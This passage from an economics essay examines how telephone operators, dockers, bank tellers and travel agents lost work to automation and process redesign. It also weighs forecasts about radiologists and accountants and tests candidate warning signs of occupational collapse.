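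Few operators moved to other telephone jobs or to private switchboards in offices and hotels. A government survey published in 1933 was based on interviews with 78 women displaced in two cities. A year after losing their jobs, 18 were working for the telephone company again and 33 had found work in other industries, seven of them on private switchboards. Many were unemployed for a time and then earned less than before.

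#### Young women who came later

Young women who grew up after a conversion were about as likely to have jobs as earlier cohorts. Conversion removed operator jobs held by 0.66 per cent of all the young women in the group, but the share with any job changed by only 0.03 percentage points. The second estimate has a standard error of 0.43 points, so at the 5 per cent level Feigenbaum and Gross cannot rule out that none of the lost jobs were replaced.

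The growth of other occupations is stronger evidence. Among young women with jobs, the share working as telephone operators fell by 1.5 percentage points after a conversion, while the share in restaurant work rose by 0.8 points and the share working as typists, stenographers and secretaries rose by 0.5. Some increase was inevitable because the shares add up to 100 percent. But if the 1.5 points had spread across other jobs in proportion to their size, restaurant work would have gained only about 0.06 points and secretarial work 0.18. Women in their early twenties often moved into secretarial work, which paid about as well as telephone work, while teenagers more often took lower-paid restaurant jobs.

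Most of the extra secretarial work was in local industries that had not employed secretaries before. Feigenbaum and Gross suggest that employers such as doctors and lawyers may have wanted secretaries all along but faced too much competition for workers from the telephone company. They found no fall in young women's wages, though their data could not rule out a change of 10 per cent in either direction. Young women's employment did fall after conversions in the cities where the Depression hit hardest. Replacing the lost jobs therefore depended on other employers being able to hire.

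### Why national employment kept growing

Sudden losses in individual cities can be hard to see in national figures if the cities convert at different times. Suppose each conversion removes two-thirds of the operators it affects, and 3 per cent of the country's telephones convert each year, which is close to the pace of the 1920s. The country then loses about 2 per cent of its operator jobs a year, so the total still grows if calls rise faster than that. Calls rose by about 5 per cent a year between 1922 and 1927, but grew very little over the next ten years. Conversions continued, and the number of operators in the telephone industry fell by 16 per cent between 1930 and 1940.

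Work that the machines could not yet do also supported employment. Dial telephones replaced operators on local calls, but people still handled long-distance calls, known as toll calls, and gave out information. Long-distance switchboards stayed manual until after 1940. This work needed more experience, which helps explain why the remaining operators were older. Large firms, hospitals and hotels also hired operators for their own switchboards. Feigenbaum and Gross counted them separately:

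| | 1910 | 1920 | 1930 | 1940 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operators in the telephone industry | 73,030 | 134,630 | 182,040 | 152,700 |
| Operators in other industries | 2,400 | 5,740 | 22,830 | 41,170 |
| Young, white, American-born women as a share of operators in the telephone industry | 71.8% | 68.5% | 59.2% | 27.8% |

By 1940, about one operator in five worked outside the telephone industry. Growth in these jobs offset some of the losses, but automatic exchanges do not seem to have caused it. In the city study, switching to automatic exchanges had no detectable effect on the number of young women operating private switchboards.

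Total operator employment understates how sharply hiring of young women fell. Between 1930 and 1940, the number of young, white, American-born women operating telephone company switchboards dropped by about 60 per cent, nearly four times the fall for all operators in the industry. The Depression and longer schooling also kept young women out of work, so automation was not the only cause. Still, tracking operators' ages as well as their number would have shown much more of the change.

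Even that researcher could have expected the end of operators' jobs too soon. In 1940 a witness told a congressional hearing that telephone service would be completely mechanised within a few years. The number of women working as operators almost doubled over the next decade, to about 342,000 at the 1950 census, and was about the same in 1960.

Sources disagree about when the number of operators peaked. *Telephone Operators*, on the engineering history website ETHW, puts the peak in the late 1940s, with more than 350,000 operators at AT&T. History News Network's *A Reunion of Maine Switchboard Operators Recalls Old Era of Telecommunications* gives the Bell System more than 220,000 in the 1950s. The ETHW figure is so close to the census total for all employers that it probably includes operators outside AT&T. Conversable Economist's *Telephone switchboard operators rise and fall* (2020) reports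 that about a million people worked on private switchboards in 1950. That seems far too high, because Feigenbaum and Gross counted only 41,170 in 1940.

A peak around 1970 fits the evidence better. The Chattanooga Times Free Press' *Remember When, Chattanooga?* cites the Bureau of Labor Statistics for a peak of about 420,000 operators in the 1970s. The Bureau's *Industry Wage Survey* (1971) reports that total employment at the main communications companies reached 820,000 in 1969, the highest since the series began in 1947. Its *Communications, 1971* (1974) reports a new record of 863,587 in 1971. These totals include many other kinds of worker, so they support the date only indirectly.

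Operators' pay may have started falling before their numbers did. Morven's *The Operator*, a museum's account of the job, says operators' wages were declining in the 1960s and white women could earn more elsewhere. AT&T hired more Black women, whom many other employers still refused to hire. In 1969, a company vice-president told a Bell conference that AT&T needed them because it had so many jobs to fill. Hand weavers' pay also fell while their numbers were still rising, but the museum gives no wage series for a proper comparison.

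National operator employment fell much faster than it had risen. More advanced switching reduced the need for operators on the calls that earlier machines had left to them. Conversable Economist reports that the telecommunications industry employed 40,000 operators by 1984 and fewer than 2,000 by 2020. Counts that include other employers are higher. Data USA's *Telephone operators* shows 42,952 people in the occupation in 2014 and 27,682 in 2023.

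## Dockers, bank tellers and travel agents

Edge work can disappear without a machine doing it. A firm may redesign the process so that the task is unnecessary, or customers may do it themselves, as telephone callers did when they started dialling their own calls. Dockers, bank tellers and travel agents all lost jobs in these ways.

### How containers took work off the docks

By the mid-twentieth century, engines moved goods over land and sea, but people still moved them between vehicles and ships. For example, people handled a crate of crockery six times on its way from an English factory to an American shop, including four times on the docks. Factory staff loaded it onto a lorry, and dockers unloaded it at the port and stowed it in a ship's hold. Across the Atlantic, other dockers lifted it out and loaded it onto another lorry, which the shop's staff unloaded.

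Dock work was hard to mechanise because crates, sacks and barrels came in every size and weight. Greenwald, in *The Political Economy of Containerization*, a study of the port of New York and New Jersey, writes that in 1950 it sometimes took hundreds of men several weeks to load or unload a ship. Labour and other dockside costs made up as much as half of total costs.

A container is a steel box about the size of a lorry trailer. Factory staff fill it, cranes move it between lorry and ship, and nobody needs to open it until it reaches the buyer. People handle the goods inside only twice, when packing and unpacking the container, and never on the docks. Cranes replaced some labour, but no machine took over the dockers' main skill of fitting mixed goods into a ship's hold. Factory staff packed the containers instead, which added little to their work because they already loaded lorries.

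Greenwald reports that by 1975 dozens of workers could load or unload a ship in hours. Suppose that 200 men once needed two 40-hour weeks to do this job, or 16,000 hours of work, and that 40 workers now need 20 hours, or 800 hours of work. Trade would then have to grow twentyfold to keep the same number of dockers busy.

Containers were most useful when every ship, crane and lorry could take the same box, and the International Organization for Standardization published common dimensions in 1968. The first container ships had docked in Britain in 1966. Within ten years, *Off the Waterfront* (El-Sahli and Upward, 2017) reports, containers carried 80 per cent of the British trade that could go in them.

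In the freight example, cheaper haulage created delivery work by lowering the price. Containers seem to have done little to lower prices at first. Bridgman (2021), in *Why Containerization Didn't Reduce Ocean Shipping Costs, At First*, finds that American import freight rates did not fall when shipping lines adopted containers. Labour costs at major American ports fell little despite enormous productivity gains, and he blames market power in the ports. Trade in goods suited to containers did grow, but he attributes this to tariff cuts that happened to favour those goods.

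Greenwald's cost figures are very different, with dockside costs falling to about 1 per cent of the total by 1975. If other costs had stayed the same, that would be a fall of 99 per cent. Bridgman's measurements of freight rates and port labour costs are better evidence than these round figures, though in both accounts ships needed far fewer hours of dock work.

People still had to fill and empty the containers, and American dockers fought to keep that work. FoundSF's *Why the 1971-72 ILWU Strike Failed*, an account sympathetic to the West Coast dockers' union, describes this "stuffing and stripping" as the issue in dispute. Employers were giving the work to other people away from the docks. Before containers, dockers had a strong bargaining position because cargo had to be handled beside the ship, but workers at any warehouse could fill a container.

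Levinson (2006), in *Container Shipping and the Decline of New York, 1955–1975*, argues that cheaper freight handling also reduced the need for manufacturers to be near their suppliers and markets, and that their departure hurt New York City especially badly.

### Labour agreements and the timing of dock losses

Britain had about a tenth as many dockers in 2001 as in 1961. Most of the fall came after containers arrived, but agreements between employers and unions influenced who lost their jobs, when and at which ports.

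The National Dock Labour Scheme began in 1947 after years of costly strikes. Dockers had often turned up and found no work, so the scheme limited the trade to registered workers, paid them for attending and guaranteed a minimum weekly wage. A new version in 1967 gave dockers permanent jobs and offered generous payments to those who chose to leave. From January 1968 to April 1970, the union refused to handle container ships at Tilbury, near London. In 1972, employers agreed not to make any registered docker redundant against his will. If his employer went out of business, another had to offer him work.

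These guarantees applied only at ports in the scheme. Felixstowe, which was outside it, installed new equipment and within a few years became the country's largest container port. London's older docks were hard for large ships to reach and poorly connected to roads and railways, and all except Tilbury closed between 1967 and 1983. The port districts of East London lost about 150,000 jobs between 1966 and 1976, around a fifth of the jobs there.

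The government abolished the scheme in July 1989. Employers made more than 7,200 dockers redundant over the next three years, and some ports dismissed their entire registered workforce. By then, containers had carried most of the relevant trade for over a decade, so the agreements had delayed many dockers' job losses by years.

El-Sahli and Upward followed individual dockers through the censuses from 1971 to 2011 and compared them with similar men in other unskilled occupations. They found that the dockers did no worse, even after 1989, and concluded that the guarantees reduced the harm the change did to workers. Doing no worse is a modest standard, because manufacturing was also shedding workers in those decades. But employment rates in districts with a major port fell relative to other districts, and the gap was still 4.1 percentage points wider in 2011 than in 1961.

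American research found that dockers' pay advantage over workers outside transport grew during containerisation. A much smaller workforce was operating far more expensive equipment.

### Why teller numbers grew alongside cash machines

Bank tellers also worked piece by piece, handling notes and cheques, and cash machines took over much of that work. *Why ATMs didn't kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did* (Oks, 2026) reports that a transaction cost a bank 27 cents by machine and $1.07 with a teller. Yet the number of American tellers rose from 500,000 to 527,000 between 1985 and 2002, while cash machines increased from 60,000 to 352,000, according to Bessen's figures in econlife's *Creative destruction from ATMs* (2015).

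Bessen argues that cash machines made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them to compete for customers. Finch Capital's *Innovative technology is displacing workers to new jobs rather than replacing the* quotes his figures for the average urban market, where a branch needed 20 tellers in 1988 and 13 in 2004, while the number of urban branches rose by 43 per cent. That works out to about 7 per cent fewer tellers in urban branches (13/20 × 1.43 ≈ 0.93). New branches therefore made up for most of the lost teller jobs but cannot explain the national increase by themselves. Some of that increase may have come from smaller towns, or from differences in the years and places the figures cover.

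Changes in the law also contributed. Conversable Economist's *ATMs and a Rising Number of Bank Tellers* (2015) notes that many states relaxed their limits on new branches in the 1980s and 1990s. Chace, in *The ATM automation meme*, gives most of the credit to a 1994 federal act that let banks open branches across state lines. He points out that most of the growth in branches came after the act, and that teller numbers did not rise in the same way in other countries. If Chace is right, cash machines were reducing demand for tellers all along and deregulation hid it. Bessen's supporters can reply that permission to open a branch is worth more when the branch is cheap to run. National totals cannot separate the effect of deregulation from the effect of cheaper branches.

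Autor observes that as machines took over routine cash handling, banks increasingly used tellers to sell credit cards, loans and investments. That work depended on customers coming into branches.

### What happened to tellers after 2010

American sources count tellers in different ways, and full-time tellers are only part of the total. The changes are clear if each count is compared only with itself:

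| Measure | Earlier | Later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tellers, Bessen's figures | 500,000 (1985) | 527,000 (2002) | +5% |
| Full-time tellers, from Oks | 332,000 (2010) | 164,000 (2022) | −51% |
| All tellers, official outlook | 502,700 (2016) | 339,200 (2025) | −33% |

The 2025 total comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Tellers*, which projects a further fall of 13 per cent, to 294,500, by 2035. The Bureau has underestimated this decline before. An older edition, which CareerPlanner reprints, projected that the country would lose 41,700 teller jobs between 2016 and 2026, but it had already lost 163,500 by 2025.

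Oks blames the smartphone for the fall in teller employment after 2010. Cash machines were widespread long before then, and teller employment was about the same in 2010 as before the financial crisis, so neither the machines nor the crisis explains the timing well. Banking apps let customers check balances, move money and deposit cheques without visiting a branch. Oks reports that the number of bank branches per person peaked in 2009 and has fallen by nearly 30 per cent since, mostly in wealthier areas that took up digital banking sooner. Bank of America closed about 40 per cent of its branches between 2008 and 2025.

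Branch closures came too late to explain the first part of the decline in tellers. Brookings' *Not all robots take your job, some become your co-worker* finds slightly more American branches in 2017 than in 2007, but by Oks's own figures the number of full-time tellers fell by 29 per cent between 2010 and 2016. The early losses therefore came mostly from having fewer tellers in each branch. Smartphones could still be the cause, because a branch with fewer visitors needs fewer tellers. The losses also fit the Bureau's other explanation, that better cash machines and video kiosks let each teller serve more people.

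The evidence for Oks is stronger in later years. The Richmond Fed describes an analysis of mobile phone data that shows steep drops in branch visits between 2019 and 2021, followed by a spike in closures, especially at large banks. *The Decline of Bank Branching* (Narayanan, Ratnadiwakara and Strahan, 2025) reports that from 2001 to 2023, branch openings and closings were both more common where customers used digital banking and readily moved their savings for better interest rates. Lending mattered little. Because customers who banked digitally also tended to move their savings, the study supports a link between digital banking and closures but does not isolate the effect of the phone. Online banking on computers was also widespread years before tellers' jobs began to disappear.

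The number of bank branches may have stopped falling. *It's official (sort of): the bank branch is back* (Vigna, 2026) reports that slightly more branches have opened than closed in each of the past three quarters. But new branches may not necessarily bring back tellers if customers visit them for advice and use their phones for everything else.

The growth phase remains a popular guide to the future. Schickling (2026), in *Vanguard Chief Economist*, a commentary by the investment company's chief economist, describes AI and jobs as still in an "ATM phase". The American vice-president, J. D. Vance, had said that the country had more tellers than when the cash machine was created. Oks replies that it has far fewer, but this depends on the count. *Automated Teller Machine (ATM)*, from the University of Michigan's Ford School, puts the number of tellers at just under 300,000 in 1970 and about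 600,000 in 2010. The official total for 2025 is still above the 1970 figure, so Vance may be literally correct, although the occupation has lost more than two-fifths of its jobs since 2010.

### Travel agents after online booking

Travel agents once searched fares and issued tickets for people who couldn't easily do it themselves. Booking websites let travellers do their own searching and typing. The St Louis Fed's FRED series *Employment for Administrative and Support and Waste Management and Remediation Services* includes a count of everyone who works in American travel agencies. The number rose from 143,500 in 1987 to a peak of 191,600 in 1997, then fell to 92,600 in 2010. It was 93,800 in 2025, after a drop and recovery during the pandemic.

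Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job* cites the economist Ernie Tedeschi for a larger fall, of more than 60 per cent since the dot-com peak. The two figures probably cover different groups. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Travel Agents* counts 61,500 people in the occupation itself in 2025.

The terrorist attacks of September 2001 hit agencies at about the same time as online booking, but the two had different effects. In 2001, agencies' output fell by 13.1 per cent and hours worked by 7 per cent, as one would expect when fewer customers fly. In 2002, output fell by only 0.4 per cent while hours fell by 13.2 per cent, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity growth in travel agencies* (2004). The Bureau attributes part of the saving in hours to the growth of internet-only firms, which did not need staff in local offices. The slump may have pushed other agencies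 to cut staff sooner than they otherwise would have.

The travel agents who stayed did relatively well. Silicon Continent reports that average weekly earnings at travel agencies rose from 87 per cent of the private-sector average in 2000 to 99 per cent in 2025. Booking was easy to separate from the rest of the job. The remaining agents moved upmarket, charged planning fees and joined groups that could offer customers upgrades.

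Higher average pay doesn't mean that every remaining agent got a raise. If an agency has three booking clerks who earn $600 a week and one trip planner who earns $1,000, average pay is $700. If the clerks lose their jobs, the average rises to $1,000 even though the planner's pay hasn't changed.

The timing of the pay rise is another reason for caution. The Bureau of Labor Statistics puts median weekly pay for full-time travel agents at $495 in 2000, $612 in 2010, $745 in 2019 and $1,106 in 2025. Pay rose about as fast as inflation in the first decade, so the typical agent gained little while half the industry's jobs were disappearing. Most of the increase came after 2019. Several years are missing from the series, and figures for such a small occupation are likely to be noisy.

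The Bureau expects almost no change in the number of travel agents by 2035, but some companies expect growth. *AI didn't kill the travel agent. Fora just became a unicorn* (Stan, 2026) describes a platform that reached a valuation of $1 billion after signing up 15,000 people as agents and giving them an AI assistant for routine work. Those 15,000 people equal about a quarter of the Bureau's total, but signing up is not the same as having a job, and some of them may sell only a few trips a year.

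### Why asking what machines can do is not enough

Economists' usual test for automation compares the cost of a person with the cost of a machine that does the same task. In 1955 no machine could pack a ship's hold with mixed cargo, so by this test dockers' jobs would have looked safe. But the container was worth adopting because it lowered the cost of the whole journey, including the weeks ships spent idle in port.

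Customers' ability to do a task themselves can limit workers' pay, just as a machine can. In the freight example, delivery costs 20 a tonne and takes 2 hours. Suppose customers can collect goods from the depot for 14 a tonne in time and fuel. They will then pay no more than 14 for delivery, so delivery workers can earn at most 7 an hour. If those workers can earn 8 elsewhere, their delivery jobs disappear even without a delivery machine.

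Sometimes no pay cut can save the work. Suppose a trip to deposit a cheque takes 20 minutes and the customer values their time at $15 an hour. The trip costs the customer $5, and the teller costs the bank another $1.07. Depositing the cheque by phone takes two minutes, or 50 cents of the customer's time, so the phone would be cheaper even if the teller worked for nothing. Low pay did protect Irish linen weavers for years, but they were competing with a machine that made the same cloth. Cheap dockers would have been more like the unpaid teller if ships still had to wait weeks for them.

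In a Financial Times column that AI Directory summarises, the economist Carl Benedikt Frey suggests that forecasters, who usually ask whether a machine can do a job, should ask whether the customer can do without it. That question works well for tellers and travel agents. For dockers, it must also be asked of the other firms in the chain, since shippers took over the packing.

Oks claims more broadly that workers lose their jobs when a new way of organising the work replaces the old one, and rarely when machines take over tasks within the old one. Power looms and motor lorries don't fit this claim well. Mills did reorganise weaving, but power looms replaced hand weavers only once they could weave cheaply enough. A forecast has to consider both reorganisation and the automation of existing tasks.

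Asking whether a redesigned process would still need a task can also produce false alarms, because almost any task looks unnecessary in some imagined process. Customers' current habits are an unreliable check on these predictions. When Citibank put cash machines in its branches in 1977, a reporter at a Queens branch found that most customers preferred to queue for a teller. But the number of cash machines in the United States rose from 31 per million people in 1975 to 1,135 in 2000.

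## How well warning signs would have worked in past cases

The histories suggest seven things that might change before machines replace the people at the edge of a system. Past collapses provide evidence on how early each sign changed, but evidence on false alarms has to come from occupations that forecasters expected to collapse and that have not, such as radiologists and accountants.

### Seven candidate signs

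| Sign | How to measure it | What would count as a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Edge workers per unit of output | Tellers per branch, or operators per thousand telephones | A steady fall |
| Relative pay | Edge workers' earnings divided by those of similar workers, such as weavers' by labourers' | A fall, especially after a rise |
| Machine cost at the best site | Cost per unit by machine and by person, in the place that suits the machine best | The machine becomes cheaper |
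| Task coverage | Share of the workers' hours spent on tasks that one machine can do | The share approaches 100 per cent |
| Trials and adoption advice | Labour saved at equal quality in a real workplace, and what the adopting organisation recommends | A large saving, or advice to adopt |
| Standard handover | Share of units that reach the next step in one agreed form, such as a container | Most units do |
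| Response of demand to price | Price elasticity of demand | It falls below the level at which extra sales offset the labour saved |

Task coverage should be measured in hours, because a job can have many small tasks and one that fills most of the day. Machine cost should be estimated for the best site, because an average over all sites can hide the first job losses. Trials need to test more than accuracy. Before AT&T's engineers recommended automatic switching in 1917, they compared it with operators on speed, accuracy, cost, versatility and customers' opinions, as Feigenbaum and Gross report.

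### How early the signs appeared

A simple rule is to date a collapse from the point when employment is 20 per cent below its peak. With a much smaller threshold, a recession could count as a collapse. The rule makes lead times look longer than they would if measured to the peak. For example, employment at American travel agencies peaked in 1997 but probably did not fall 20 per cent below that peak until about 2002.

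Many of the old employment counts are years apart. In those cases, the table gives the years of the last count above the line and the first count below it, and gives the lead time as a corresponding range. A dash means the historical record does not support a figure.

| Workers or animals | Sign | Signal date | 20% below peak | Lead time | Visible at the time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British hand weavers | Pay falls relative to labourers' | By 1820 | 1833–1850 | 13–30 years or more | Yes |
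| British hand weavers | Power loom pays even against weavers on a labourer's wage | 1822 | 1833–1850 | 11–28 years | To mill owners |
| American city horses | Lorry is better on long routes | By 1911 | 1910–1920 | Probably under 10 years | Yes |
| American farm horses | Price falls relative to the cost of rearing | 1915–1925 | – | – | Yes |
| American telephone operators, nationally | AT&T recommends automatic switching | 1917 | After 1970 | Over 50 years | Inside AT&T |
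| American telephone operators, one small city | Preparations for conversion begin | 2–3 years before | Year of conversion | 2–3 years | In part |
| American data entry workers | Official forecast based on new equipment | 1974 | After 2000 | Over 25 years | Yes |
| British dockers | Standard container sizes | 1968 | – | – | Yes |
| American bank tellers (full-time) | Fewer tellers per branch | By 2004 | 2010–2016 | 6–12 years or more | Yes |
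| American bank tellers (full-time) | Fewer branches per person | After 2009 | 2010–2016 | Under 7 years | Yes |
| American travel agency staff | Task coverage | – | About 2002 | – | – |
| American cotton mill workers | Demand stops responding to price | – | By 1995 | – | No, estimated later |

The number of workers per unit of output is easy to track but gives poor warning. Between 1902 and 1937, the number of American telephones rose about tenfold and the industry's employment about fivefold, so employment per telephone halved. National operator employment kept growing for decades afterwards. Tellers per branch also fell for at least 16 years while the total number of tellers held up. A machine that complements workers would also lower this ratio, so a fall cannot distinguish growing employment from employment that is about to collapse.

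Relative pay was a better warning sign for the hand weavers, whose earnings fell at least 13 years before their numbers did. But new weavers entering the trade caused much of that early fall, so it was only partly a warning about machines. An earlier rise in pay may also be a warning, because it makes replacing workers more worthwhile. Weavers' pay surged before the power loom became profitable, railway horses became more expensive, and AT&T cited operators' rising wages in its records as one of its reasons for automating.

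Comparing a machine's cost with two different wages is more informative than comparing it with one. At first the power loom was cheaper only than well-paid weavers. Once it was also cheaper than weavers paid a labourer's wage, they could no longer protect their jobs by taking a modest pay cut. The comparison with the lower wage gives less notice but is a more serious warning.

AT&T's advice of 1917 correctly described how operators would lose their jobs and where the losses would start. But an operator in a small town could have worked for another forty years unaffected. Preparations in her own town, such as new equipment and directories, would have been a much more useful warning. Feigenbaum and Gross report that exchanges needed temporary operators in the months before a conversion. So local hiring could have stayed steady, or even grown, just before most of the jobs disappeared.

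### Radiologists

In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical images. He thought it obvious that AI would outperform radiologists within five years, or ten at most. According to *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), he compared them to the cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff but has not yet looked down.

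Radiology looked easy to automate because the images are digital, the task is pattern recognition, and researchers can score the answers. In *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, Mousa describes a 2017 model that detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists. American regulators have since cleared more than 700 radiology models.

The number of American radiologists nevertheless grew. Imaging Technology News (2024) reports that 30,723 were enrolled with Medicare, the public health insurer for older people, in 2014 and 36,024 in 2023, a rise of 17 per cent. AuntMinnie's *Radiologist pipeline trails increase in training positions* uses a different count and reports a 12 per cent rise in practising radiologists between 2010 and 2022, but only from 11.1 to 11.5 per 100,000 people. Contrary to Hinton's advice, training positions rose by a third between 2010 and 2025,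 from 1,090 to 1,449.

Radiologists' average income also rose, reaching $520,000 in 2025, 48 per cent more than in 2015, according to Mousa. Quiroz-Gutierrez cites a survey that puts it at $571,000. Hospitals also struggle to hire the technologists who operate the scanners. *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (Jones, 2026) reports that the San Francisco Bay Area has about 2,920 of them, roughly 600 fewer than expected for a labour market of its size.

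#### Why the forecast missed

Mousa first explains that most of the models looked for one condition in one type of image, so a radiologist would have needed dozens of them to cover a day's work. Accuracy could also drop by up to 20 percentage points at a hospital whose scans were not in the training data. One radiologist described a model that mistook surgical staples for bleeding.

Payment rules and malpractice insurance also kept doctors involved in reading scans. The public insurers Medicare and Medicaid pay for a scan only if a licensed physician makes the final reading. Malpractice insurers often exclude diagnoses that software makes alone, because one fault could harm many patients.

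Reading images was also only part of a radiologist's job. A 2012 study found that staff radiologists at three hospitals spent 36 per cent of their time on it and the rest on other work, such as supervising scans, advising other doctors and teaching. A reader of Mousa's essay objected that many radiologists now work remotely and do little except read images, so the average may hide a group with much higher task coverage.

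Demand for scans grew while radiologists were becoming more productive. When hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s, radiologists at one Vancouver hospital became 27 per cent more productive with plain X-rays and 98 per cent more productive with CT scans. In the United States, the number of scans per insured patient rose 60 per cent between 2000 and 2008. Results came back in about half the time, so doctors ordered scans whose results would once have arrived too late to be useful. Faster reading does not explain all the growth, because an ageing population and wider insurance coverage also raised demand in later years.

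#### A false alarm or an early one

Gans, who was in the audience in 2016, separates Hinton's prediction about reading images from his advice to stop training radiologists. The prediction was within Hinton's expertise, but the advice depended on how hospitals organise work, what insurers will pay for and how many scans doctors order. Hinton said in 2025 that he had been talking only about image analysis.

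Recent trials make the prediction look better. European breast screening programmes often have two radiologists read each X-ray. *Three Futures for the Diagnostic Radiologist* (2026) describes a trial called MASAI, in which one radiologist with AI performed as well as two without it. The reading workload fell by 44 per cent. In a British trial, AI replaced the second reader, and human reading fell by 46 per cent with no loss of performance. A radiologist remained accountable in both trials.

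By a rough calculation, if AI cut the time spent reading all images by 46 per cent, a radiologist who spends 36 per cent of the day reading would save about 17 per cent of their working time. A 20 per cent increase in scans would offset that saving, provided the rest of the work grew in proportion. Caseloads actually rose by 25 per cent between 2018 and early 2025. But a remote radiologist who reads for 90 per cent of the day would save 41 per cent, and scans would have to rise by about 70 per cent to offset that.

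Some hospital managers already want AI to take over more of radiologists' work. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, has said that AI could replace many radiologists now, according to AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk*, which disagrees with him. Hinton's forecast was a false alarm about employment within ten years, but it may still come true later if regulators and insurers stop requiring a doctor to read each scan.

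Gans compares radiologists to the canary that miners used to detect gas. A canary can die for reasons other than gas, but a live one is good evidence that the air is safe. Radiologists seemed very exposed to automation, so he finds it encouraging for other workers that they are doing well. *Radiology Automation Does Not Generalize to Other Jobs* is more sceptical, because the law stops customers from hiring anyone except a radiologist. This objection is strong for occupations without that protection, such as translation, where the success of radiologists is weak evidence that jobs are safe.

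### Accountants

The economist Christoph Herpfer told Quiroz-Gutierrez that in the 1990s people expected spreadsheet software to eliminate accountants. The software took over routine calculation, and accountants moved into advisory work. According to Silicon Continent, a well-known 2013 study estimated a 94 per cent probability that computers could automate the work of accountants and auditors.

For *The Future of Employment*, Frey and Osborne (2013) held a workshop with machine learning researchers to label 70 occupations as automatable or not, choosing those they felt most confident about. An occupation counted as automatable only if computer-controlled equipment could do all its tasks, given enough data. They then described each occupation with nine scores from a government database, for qualities such as manual dexterity, originality and negotiation. A statistical model learned which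 scores went with which label and estimated the probability of automation for 702 occupations.

Frey and Osborne tested the model by training it on half of the occupations they had labelled and checking it against the other half, repeating this a hundred times. Given one occupation they had labelled automatable and one they had not, the model ranked the first higher about 89 per cent of the time. This shows that their labels were consistent, but not that they were right, because nobody yet knew which occupations computers would take over.

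The 94 per cent was therefore an estimate of whether the job was technically automatable. Frey and Osborne did not try to forecast employment, but they suggested that occupations with high scores could be automated over "perhaps a decade or two" and treated the ranking as a rough timeline. Many readers reasonably took a high score as a warning.

The United States had 1,579,800 accountants and auditors in 2024, according to O*NET OnLine's *National Employment Trends*. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects their number to grow by 5 per cent by 2034, while the number of bookkeeping and accounting clerks falls by 6 per cent. Employers could split off the routine recording of transactions more easily than they could do without someone to sign an audit. Warnings about accountants may have been partly right about the tasks but wrong about which job would shrink. The projections could also be wrong,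 since the Bureau badly underestimated the fall in the number of bank tellers.

Frey and Osborne's 2013 model gave travel agents a probability of automation of just under 10 per cent, although American travel agencies had lost half their staff by 2010. The model took account of travel agents' social skills but not of whether customers could book for themselves. The suggested period of two decades runs until 2033, so accountants could still lose jobs within it, but anyone who left the profession in 2013 would have left at least a decade too early.

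### Machines that failed for decades

New machines have often performed badly for years before they replaced anyone. Cartwright's loom, the first electric cabs and AT&T's early automatic exchanges all disappointed. Anyone judging by those trials would have wrongly concluded that weavers, cab horses and operators were safe.

Widespread adoption can mislead too. In 1998, American regulators approved software that marked suspicious areas on breast X-rays. From 2001, Medicare paid radiologists an extra $7 for each screening X-ray they read with it. By 2010, radiologists used such software on about 74 per cent of US breast X-rays. Mousa explains that the software was a disappointment, even though such wide use looks like a strong sign that machines would soon replace radiologists.

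Researchers examined 430,000 screening X-rays taken at 43 clinics between 1998 and 2002. At the seven clinics that adopted software to point out possible cancers, doctors performed 20 per cent more biopsies without finding more cancers. In a 2004 experiment, specialists found barely half of the cancers with the software's prompts, compared with 68 per cent for specialists without them. Many of those with prompts seemed to assume that an image was clear if the software marked nothing. In 2018 Medicare stopped paying extra for the software.

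The old software and the recent AI trials both involved a machine helping to read breast X-rays, but they differed in how much human reading the machine could remove without harming the result. Markus' Academy's *Luis Garicano on AI and Messy Jobs* (2026) summarises a talk in which the economist makes a related distinction between AI that helps people and AI that can replace them. The dividing line, which he calls the *autonomy threshold*, is the level at which AI can finish a task alone. The number of workers using a tool is weak evidence of which side of the threshold it is on.

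### Few cases, chosen with hindsight

The collapses in the table are a small and unrepresentative sample. Historians study hand weavers and telephone operators partly because so many of them lost their jobs. At best, these cases show how often a sign appeared before a collapse. To find out how often the sign appeared without a collapse, researchers would have to apply the same measure to occupations that survived.

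False alarms matter more when collapses are rare. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 occupations will collapse in the next ten years. A sign that appears in 16 of them and in 10 per cent of the 980 that survive would flag 114 occupations, of which only about one in seven would collapse. If a second sign had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the first's, requiring both signs would flag about 23 occupations, of which 13 would collapse, but it would miss seven of the 20. In practice the errors would probably overlap, because one technical advance can cause several signs to appear.

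An article by the Bureau of Labor Statistics provides a partial test of such warnings. For occupations that writers on automation had cited as vulnerable, it compares growth from 2008 to 2018 with growth in the previous decade and projected growth to 2029. It finds little evidence that job losses in those occupations were speeding up. However, the actual figures end before the recent advances in AI, and the projections still need to be checked against actual employment.

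The article also shows how much forecasts depend on naming the right occupation. Some estimates count about three million drivers as vulnerable to self-driving lorries, but only 1.7 million drive heavy lorries, and some of those, such as cement lorry drivers, do not work on the long motorway routes that suit automation best. Hindsight removes this problem in the historical cases. We now know that the job to watch in a bank was the teller's, but a forecaster in 1985 might equally have chosen branch managers or cheque processors.

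Hindsight also makes it easier to choose the warning sign. Someone who knows that bank branches closed after 2009 can pick branches per person, but a bank analyst in 2009 would have had dozens of other statistics to watch. A fair test would fix the occupation, the sign and the threshold in advance, then wait for the outcome.

### Signs of possibility and signs of timing

High task coverage, a successful trial, a standard handover and a machine that is cheaper at the best site all show that a collapse in employment is possible. These signs can appear decades early because the machine may still be too expensive elsewhere, or because other parts of the business have to change first. When demand responds weakly to price, further savings in labour will reduce employment, as they did in the cotton mills, even if people still do part of the work. This weak response does not itself make replacement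 possible.

A fall in relative pay comes closer to showing when workers will be replaced, especially if the machine's cost limits their pay. It fails as a sign when workers can easily leave for other jobs. Preparations at individual workplaces, such as AT&T's new equipment and temporary staff, gave the most precise dates. But operators got only two or three years' warning, and the preparations didn't show when operators elsewhere in the country would be replaced.

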